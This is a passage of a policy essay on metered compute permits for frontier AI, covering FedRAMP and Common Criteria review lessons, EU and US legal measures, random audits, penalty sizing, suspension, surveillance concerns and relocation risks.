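The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that a review cost about $380,000 per service. If five agencies each did a review at that price, they would spend $1.9 million. If one did the review and the other four each spent $20,000 reading it, the total would be $460,000. But any mistake the first agency made could spread to the other four, especially if they accepted the review without reading it.

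FedRAMP authorisation used to take over a year on average, by which time many AI developers would have replaced the model. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the programme, estimates that it now takes about five weeks (Nextgov, *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year*, 2025). GSA (2025) also counted 114 authorisations in fiscal 2025 by July, more than twice the total for the previous year. These figures don't show whether the faster reviews find as many problems. People who used to work for FedRAMP told ProPublica that the programme, with roughly two dozen employees left, had become little more than a rubber stamp.

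The programme's best-documented failure predates the faster reviews. It involved GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. The Justice Department reviewed GCC High, approved it in early 2020 and soon began using it. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the services encrypt data. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they still didn't have what they wanted, and FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023.

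A new team restarted the review in 2024, got through only two of the system's many services and reported a "lack of confidence" in assessing its security. FedRAMP authorised the system anyway in December 2024, largely because agencies across Washington were already using it, and attached a warning about unknown risks. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams.

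A permit regulator could face the same pressure if purchasers could use a model during its evaluation. A temporary package with a fixed end date would limit that pressure, but only if the regulator was willing to let it lapse and leave departments without a service they depended on.

The case also shows how each party can assume that another has checked. Microsoft paid the assessors. According to a former reviewer, two of them privately told FedRAMP that they couldn't get the information they needed. One of the two, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully check. GSA now says FedRAMP's role is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk themselves, but ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff to do so.

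Purchasers don't always use FedRAMP, even when required to. Nine agencies reported using cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation in early fiscal 2023. Some of the reasons agencies gave GAO were understandable, such as a specialised need or a service they had bought before the programme existed.

FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a public draft of its 2026 rules, would bar agencies from adding security requirements for a certified service unless the agency head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. That is sensible for facts that don't vary between agencies, such as whether a data centre encrypts its disks, but it would be a bad rule for AI risk grades, which depend on what each department uses the model for. Departments could share the proof of identity and the core test results, and each would still test the product on its own work.

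Suppliers don't always want to reuse evidence either. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that no participants in the first pilot of its faster process were interested in reusing existing assessments such as SOC 2.

### Recognition across borders

The Common Criteria are a shared set of rules for testing the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards, and they do for many countries roughly what FedRAMP does for American agencies. A licensed laboratory tests the product, a national authority issues a certificate, and about thirty countries have agreed to recognise each other's certificates. A more demanding evaluation can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take a year or more, so the supplier may have moved on to a newer version by the time it gets the certificate.

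The rules have seven levels of assurance. Since 2014, the countries have generally recognized one another's test results only up to the second level, unless the test follows requirements they developed together. Some European countries have accepted higher levels from one another.

Certificates can also mislead purchasers who don't read the conditions. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a level 4 certificate in 2002, but the evaluation assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent and didn't cover hostile networks. In 2003 the Blaster worm spread through computers running Windows 2000 and other versions of Windows.

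AI permits could probably follow the same pattern. Countries might accept one another's proof of a model's identity fairly soon, and one another's meter readings once they trusted the hardware. Risk grades would take longer, since even government institutes with no permit charge at stake have obtained different scores on the same test.

### A trial with real purchasers

The examples here do not show a purchaser choosing an AI product, or paying more for it, because of attested evidence. Delve's customers paid for certificates, but perhaps only because their own customers demanded them. Agencies reuse FedRAMP authorisations, but the government requires them to use the programme. Ammann and Dalrymple describe a demand for verified claims but do not cite a contract.

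A trial could measure that directly:

1. Researchers recruit purchasing staff from departments, banks, hospitals, businesses and AI developers, and give them pairs of similar bids for something they might really buy.
2. One bid in each pair has no extra evidence. The other, chosen at random, has no extra evidence, an unsigned summary or the full attested package.
3. Some packages contain a deliberate fault, such as an expired date, the hash of an older model or an exclusion for the intended use.
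4. The researchers record which bid people choose, the most they would pay for each, how long the review takes and whether they notice the faults.

The unsigned summary would make the same claims as the package, so comparing how often each won would show whether purchasers value the proof as well as the information. If both won equally often, purchasers would be responding to the claims and ignoring the attestation.

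Without extra evidence, each bid should win about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65%, the researchers would need roughly 170 decisions for each of the three versions, or about 510 in total. If each person made six decisions, that would take 85 people, and probably more, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Comparing banks with hospitals would need a much larger trial.

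People often overstate what they would spend when the money is hypothetical, so a second stage should use real contracts. A government could ask for the package in a random selection of its AI tenders and compare prices, review times and winning suppliers with those in its other tenders. It would have to randomise whole tenders, since bidders for the same contract should face the same rules.

Review time may determine who can afford the evidence. Suppose a package costs $1.5 million to produce and saves each purchaser 20 hours of checking at $100 an hour, or $2,000. It would need 750 purchasers for the savings to cover its cost. A popular chatbot could easily have that many, but the maker of a specialised hospital system probably wouldn't, and would need its customers to pay a higher price for the evidence.

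## Who could require permits, and how would cheating be punished?

A regulator can't charge for compute or stop a training run unless the law gives it that power. European and American measures already contain parts of a permit scheme, including compute thresholds, licences for large groups of chips and fines for false reports. But none of the four measures closest to a full scheme meters how much compute a developer uses.

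| Measure | Does it meter use? | Does it limit compute? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, the developer estimates its own training compute | No | Notice above 10²⁵ FLOP, followed by safety duties |
| US export rule of 19 November 2026 | No, it counts chip capacity | Yes, for customers based in China and other listed countries | A licence above the threshold, and checks on customers |
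| Chip Security Act, not yet law in early December 2026 | No | No | A way to check where exported chips are |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | No | Nothing compulsory; it invites developers to show the government new models before release |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when the total compute used to train a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. A permit would charge for a similar total. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the Act's total includes all compute meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning. But developers calculate it without a meter and pay no fee as it grows.

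Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act let it demand documents, evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information. However, the Act doesn't limit compute. A developer can carry out an enormous training run without breaking any rule if it reports the run on time and manages the risks.

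### The American export rule

The United States limits compute, but only for some customers. Companies based in China couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of that route. Suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

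Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100's TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 750.

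At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, which is close to the EU threshold. They would take 21 years to finish the run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the permit example. A limit on capacity therefore also limits yearly use, and an inspector can check it by counting chips. The limit is crude because a customer could exceed it by renting 800 chips for an afternoon but not by renting 700 all year. It applies to a single data centre or several linked ones that work as a unit, so a company might also stay below it by renting 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites.

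The rule relies on suppliers to investigate their customers. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that if the data centre won't provide enough information, the Bureau presumes the exporter knew about a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt first. A permit regulator could treat missing meter records the same way, so that developers wouldn't benefit from losing them.

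The Bureau's legal authority is less certain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had advised that its export regulations didn't cover the service of providing computing capacity. It had also supported a bill that would have extended its authority. The Bureau now maintains that the restriction on some of these rentals dates from 2023, a claim that The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief. A charge on every FLOP used inside the United States would be even further from the ordinary meaning of an export, so an American permit scheme would almost certainly need a new law.

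### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would help a regulator find chips but not measure what they do. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify that exported advanced chips haven't reached countries such as China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by companies and signals that reveal a chip's location.

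The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 26 March 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to put the bill in the final package. Congress still had to pass that package, as it has done every year for half a century.

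Companies disagreed about whether chip tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. Nvidia then announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for government audits. The announcement makes it hard to argue that basic tracking is infeasible, but it doesn't show that the software would work if an owner tried to fake a chip's location.

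If Congress passes the bill, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require the first checks, according to the committee's text as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). More advanced checks could take about four years, because the department would have two years to assess them and two more to require them. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random. An operator who knows the date could move undeclared chips before the inspectors arrive.

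### Executive Order 14409

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, is mainly about security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order directs agencies to protect government systems from AI-enabled attacks. The order also sets up a framework under which developers can give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The framework is based on a model's capabilities, which officials judge by classified tests, and has no compute allowance.

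Trump's AI executive order is officially voluntary for developers. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* quotes a clause that rules out using it to create "mandatory governmental licensing". Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* nevertheless calls the result a licensing regime in practice, and a bad one, because companies cannot find out what they must do to get approval. Soon after the order, the administration cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request.

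According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the government used an export-control order to impose the 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's models. The episode shows that the government could stop releases using export controls, but not that Executive Order 14409 created such a power. A developer who knows the government has this power may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

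De Mooy also explains that a president can't create a licensing system by executive order unless a law already grants the power. Compulsory permits would therefore require an act of Congress or, in Europe, a change to the AI Act. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests reaching approval in stages. Developers would first notify the government of a large training run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as companies already do before rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. A metered permit would add a charge for compute to the last stage.

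### How random audits would work

Christoph's permit scheme depends on random audits and rising penalties. The regulator would choose some training runs at random and inspect them at short notice. Auditors could count the chips, compare the meter readings with power records and have a second evaluator test the model. Because no developer could predict which runs the regulator would choose, each would have a reason to keep all its records accurate.

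Some audits might not require a visit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips that are supposed to be idle. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared job, though the auditor learns nothing about the work itself.

The chance of catching a cheat depends on how often the regulator audits and how good the audits are:

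chance of being caught = share of runs audited × share of cheats an audit finds

If the regulator audits one run in eight and each audit has an 80% chance of detecting cheating, it catches one cheat in ten. Auditing one run in four would double that share. At the original audit rate, even perfect audits would catch only one cheat in eight.

### How large a penalty has to be

In the permit example, a false grade saves the developer $24 million. A developer that weighs only expected cost will cheat unless:

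chance of being caught × total sanction > money saved

If the regulator catches one cheat in ten, the total sanction must exceed $240 million. That total includes repaying the $24 million, so the fine itself must exceed $216 million.

| Chance of being caught | Total sanction needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | $480 million |
| 10% | $240 million |
| 25% | $96 million |
| 50% | $48 million |

American export penalties would often be too small to deter cheating. A legal advisory on Mondaq gives the maximum civil penalty as about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If a permit law copied this rule and treated the $24 million as the value of the transaction, the maximum would be $48 million, which deters only if the regulator catches at least half of all cheats. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, as in the EU model, would be large enough for any developer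 with turnover above $8 billion, because it would exceed $240 million.

A large fine doesn't deter a company that can't pay it. A start-up with $60 million in assets loses the same amount whether the fine is $60 million or $240 million. To deter such start-ups, the regulator would have to catch 40% of those that cheat, or require a deposit before the run. Criminal liability for managers could also help, because they would have something to lose even if the company went bankrupt. Export law already allows up to 20 years in prison for individuals, though prosecutors generally reserve criminal charges for the most serious cases.

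The developer may also gain much more from cheating than it saves on permits. Suppose hiding a training run lets it release a model six weeks before its rivals, and this lead is worth $500 million. At the same 10% chance of being caught, the sanction would have to exceed $5 billion. The sanction calculated from permit charges is therefore a minimum.

Very large fines are dangerous if auditors make mistakes. Suppose auditors wrongly accuse 2% of the honest developers they audit. If they audit one run in eight, an honest developer faces a 0.25% chance of a $240 million fine on each run, or an average cost of $600,000. The mistakes also weaken deterrence slightly, because developers who comply can still be fined, and the fine would have to rise to about $246 million to make up for this. Letting developers appeal before they pay would protect honest ones better than a smaller fine would.

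Penalties that rise with each offence are a sensible response to honest mistakes, but they can make deliberate cheating profitable. Suppose the total sanction for a first offence is $60 million and later offences cost much more. A developer that cheats on every run will be caught, on average, on the tenth. By then it has saved $240 million and owes $60 million, and it can avoid the higher penalties by complying from then on. To prevent this, the regulator should re-examine a developer's earlier runs whenever it finds a deliberate violation and recover what the developer saved on each. It could keep the low first penalty for developers that report their own errors.

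### Suspending permits

A regulator could suspend a cheating company's permits, either instead of fining it or in addition. Similarly, export law lets the government deny a serious violator the right to export. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a system in which a company that refuses oversight loses the chance to accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. With the chip licences described earlier, the registry could stop issuing new licences to a violator.

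Suspension is expensive because the developer still has to pay for idle chips. A developer renting 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each pays $4.8 million a day, so a 50-day suspension would waste $240 million. The delay could cost more than the wasted rent. Hyperdimensional argues that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up.

A larger developer loses more from a suspension, so the regulator wouldn't need to calculate a separate fine for each company. A suspension also works on a company with no money, and it stops the activity that worried the regulator. A rich developer can treat a fine as a price for breaking the rules, but it couldn't pay to recover the time lost to a suspension.

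Suspending a developer also harms its customers. De Mooy notes that the 19-day shutdown affected every organisation that relied on Anthropic's models, and that they had no warning. A regulator might hesitate to suspend a developer whose models run in hospitals, just as FedRAMP found it hard to reject a Microsoft service that agencies already used. If large developers expected this hesitation, the threat of suspension would deter only small ones.

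The regulator could avoid most of this harm by suspending permits for new training while letting the developer continue to serve customers with existing models. It would need meters or workload checks to make sure the developer didn't train on chips it had declared for inference. If an existing model was dangerous, the regulator would still have to withdraw it rather than just fine the developer.

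### How errors combine

All these calculations assume that the regulator knows when somebody has cheated. In a permit scheme that knowledge depends on several links. The meter has to count correctly, the log has to name the right model, the evaluator has to test the version that customers use, and the grade has to be accurate. If each of the four links is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is:

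0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

Nearly one case in five would therefore contain an error. For the whole chain to be right 95% of the time, each link would have to be right about 98.7% of the time. If errors tend to occur in the same cases, the whole chain is right more than 81% of the time, up to a maximum of 95%. If no two errors occur in the same case, it is right only 80% of the time.

A cheat will look for the scheme's weakest link. If three links are right 99% of the time but the evaluator can be fooled in half of all attempts, the cheat will target the evaluator rather than the meter. The average quality of the links is therefore a poor guide to the scheme's chance of catching anyone.

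Errors combine differently when two checks look for the same violation, because only one of them has to find it. If each check misses 20% of violations and their mistakes are independent, both miss:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%

If both checks rely on the same data, they may miss the same violations, and their joint miss rate could be as high as 20%. For example, a regulator might compare a developer's chip-hours with its power use. If the developer owns the data centre and supplies both records, it can alter them to match. A power reading from the electricity company would be a much better second check.

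Adding a second, independent check can greatly reduce the necessary penalty. If each check catches 10% of cheats, the two together catch 19%, so the penalty needed to deter the $24 million cheat falls from $240 million to about $126 million. If the second check catches only cheats that the first already catches, the necessary penalty stays at $240 million.

Extra checks also produce extra false alarms. Two independent checks that each wrongly flag 3% of honest developers would together flag about 6%. Requiring both to flag a developer would reduce this to about 0.1% but let far more cheats escape. The regulator could investigate when either check flags a developer and punish only when other evidence confirms the cheating.

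### Surveillance of private work

A company might reasonably fear that the government would later use a meter installed to count FLOP to find out what the company was working on. Records of who rents which chips, and when, can already reveal a secret product or an unannounced partnership. The version of the Chip Security Act that Rehman examined would also allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could help to verify a future treaty. The same information would be valuable to anyone who wanted to control or attack the data centres that hold the chips.

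Regulators can answer part of this objection by collecting less data. They need only the total compute used to charge for a permit, so they don't have to see the customer's data, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that auditors receive anonymised usage reports. The new export rule is mostly about who owns a data centre's customers, not what they ask a model. But anonymised reports wouldn't be enough to audit a particular developer, and there are so few frontier developers that anyone could guess which one had used 50,000 chips for three months.

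A permit law could bar the regulator from using the records for anything else and require it to delete the detailed ones after a fixed period. These protections are worth having, but a later government could remove them while the meters stayed in the chips. The objection is therefore stronger against equipment that can read private work than against a counter that can report only a total.

### Power over who may compute

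A regulator that issues permits can also refuse them. De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations had access to restricted models in August, with no published criteria for choosing them. Hyperdimensional argues that confining frontier AI to a narrow group would itself be dangerous, because the group would probably consist of already powerful governments and companies. A permit scheme with a tight cap could restrict access in this way even without favouritism, because the richest developers could buy most of the units.

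Permits could also leave officials with less discretion than they have now. If the price and the method for setting the multiplier were published, a developer would know the requirements before it spent anything. Hyperdimensional itself suggests that the AI industry would prefer clear and predictable regulation to the present arrangement.

De Mooy's proposals for model reviews would suit permits too. She wants a maximum review period, a written reason for every decision and an appeal to a different authority. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. That last rule protects developers from endless delay, but under a permit scheme it would automatically approve a dangerous training run if the regulator was slow. The scheme could instead let the run proceed at the highest multiplier, unless the regulator gave a specific legal reason to stop it.

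None of this would restrain a government determined to reward its friends. An independent court could overturn an unfair refusal, but perhaps only after the developer had lost critical months.

### Small developers and relocation

A high threshold exempts small developers from a reporting duty, but it doesn't protect them from a metered scheme that covers smaller runs. Suppose records, meters and legal advice cost every developer $2 million a year. This would add 0.7% to the chip rental bill of the developer that pays $278 million, and about 14% to the bill of one with a run a twentieth of the size.

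The regulator could pay for the meters or exempt developers whose yearly compute use falls below a set total. Checking for common ownership, as suppliers must now do for Chinese customers, would make it harder for a large company to qualify for the exemption by splitting itself up.

Relocation is a more serious threat because it could make the whole scheme pointless. When the United States tightened its controls on chip sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand quickly climbed the ranking of AI chip importers. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* attributes much of this to data centres that sold computing power back to Chinese companies. The Bureau wrote its first rule on exports to third countries for Chinese companies in October 2023 but did not explicitly cover remote access until three years later.

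Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a congressman who voted for strict satellite export rules in 1998, warns that companies may replace American technology altogether. Foreign manufacturers responded to those rules by building satellites without American parts and advertising the fact. He sees the same shift beginning in AI and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

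American law could still reach a data centre that moved abroad. The November rule applies to American chips anywhere in the world, even inside foreign-made equipment, and covers chips already installed if their use changes. A permit law could apply to chips in the same way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* goes further and proposes selling advanced chips only to countries whose own regulation is certified. The EU can also influence developers abroad by restricting access to its market, regardless of where they train their models.

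These replies work only while developers need American chips or European customers, so the satellite example matters. But that example involved rules that made American parts difficult to buy, and Huawei's Chinese customers face similar restrictions. The example permit adds $40 million to a rent of $278 million, or about 14%, which is a weaker reason to abandon a familiar supplier than being unable to buy from it. A much tighter cap, with permits ten times as expensive, would create a stronger reason to switch.

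Tracking chips could increase exports to trustworthy customers. An earlier draft of the Chip Security Act, published by the House Rules Committee, suggests that better detection of smuggling could let the government relax some controls and approve larger shipments to more countries. A permit scheme could similarly give countries easier access to chips if they accept meters.

### Paying for verification before deciding on limits

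Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, a policy research organisation, say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that governments should prepare to verify limits on AI development without yet deciding to impose them. They were responding to AI company employees who had asked governments to slow frontier AI development. They are unsure whether the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh the harm, particularly if governments regulated badly. If limits became necessary, they would prefer to move companies' resources away from the riskiest research rather than ration compute in general.

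They argue for starting now because a government could decide to impose limits within weeks of a frightening incident but couldn't produce trustworthy meters that quickly. Petrie and Aarne expect that replacing the unmetered chips alone will take years. Without preparation, the government might have to choose between trusting developers' own reports and imposing a blunt measure, such as a ban on new data centres. If limits turned out to be unnecessary, it would have lost the research money but could still use the technology to protect models from theft or to show customers which model they were using.

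Fist and colleagues set five tests for such preparation. It should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never arise. It should also avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that is likely to be misused.

Research on meters and attestation passes these tests fairly easily. A compulsory permit on all compute probably fails the first two, because it would charge for harmless work as well as dangerous work. Installing dormant meters in every new chip is harder to judge. It would save years if a government later needed to limit compute, but it would also give every later government the equipment to do so, including one that wanted to control its critics. A legislature could pay for prototypes and hostile testing now,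 and hold separate votes on installing the meters and on switching them on.
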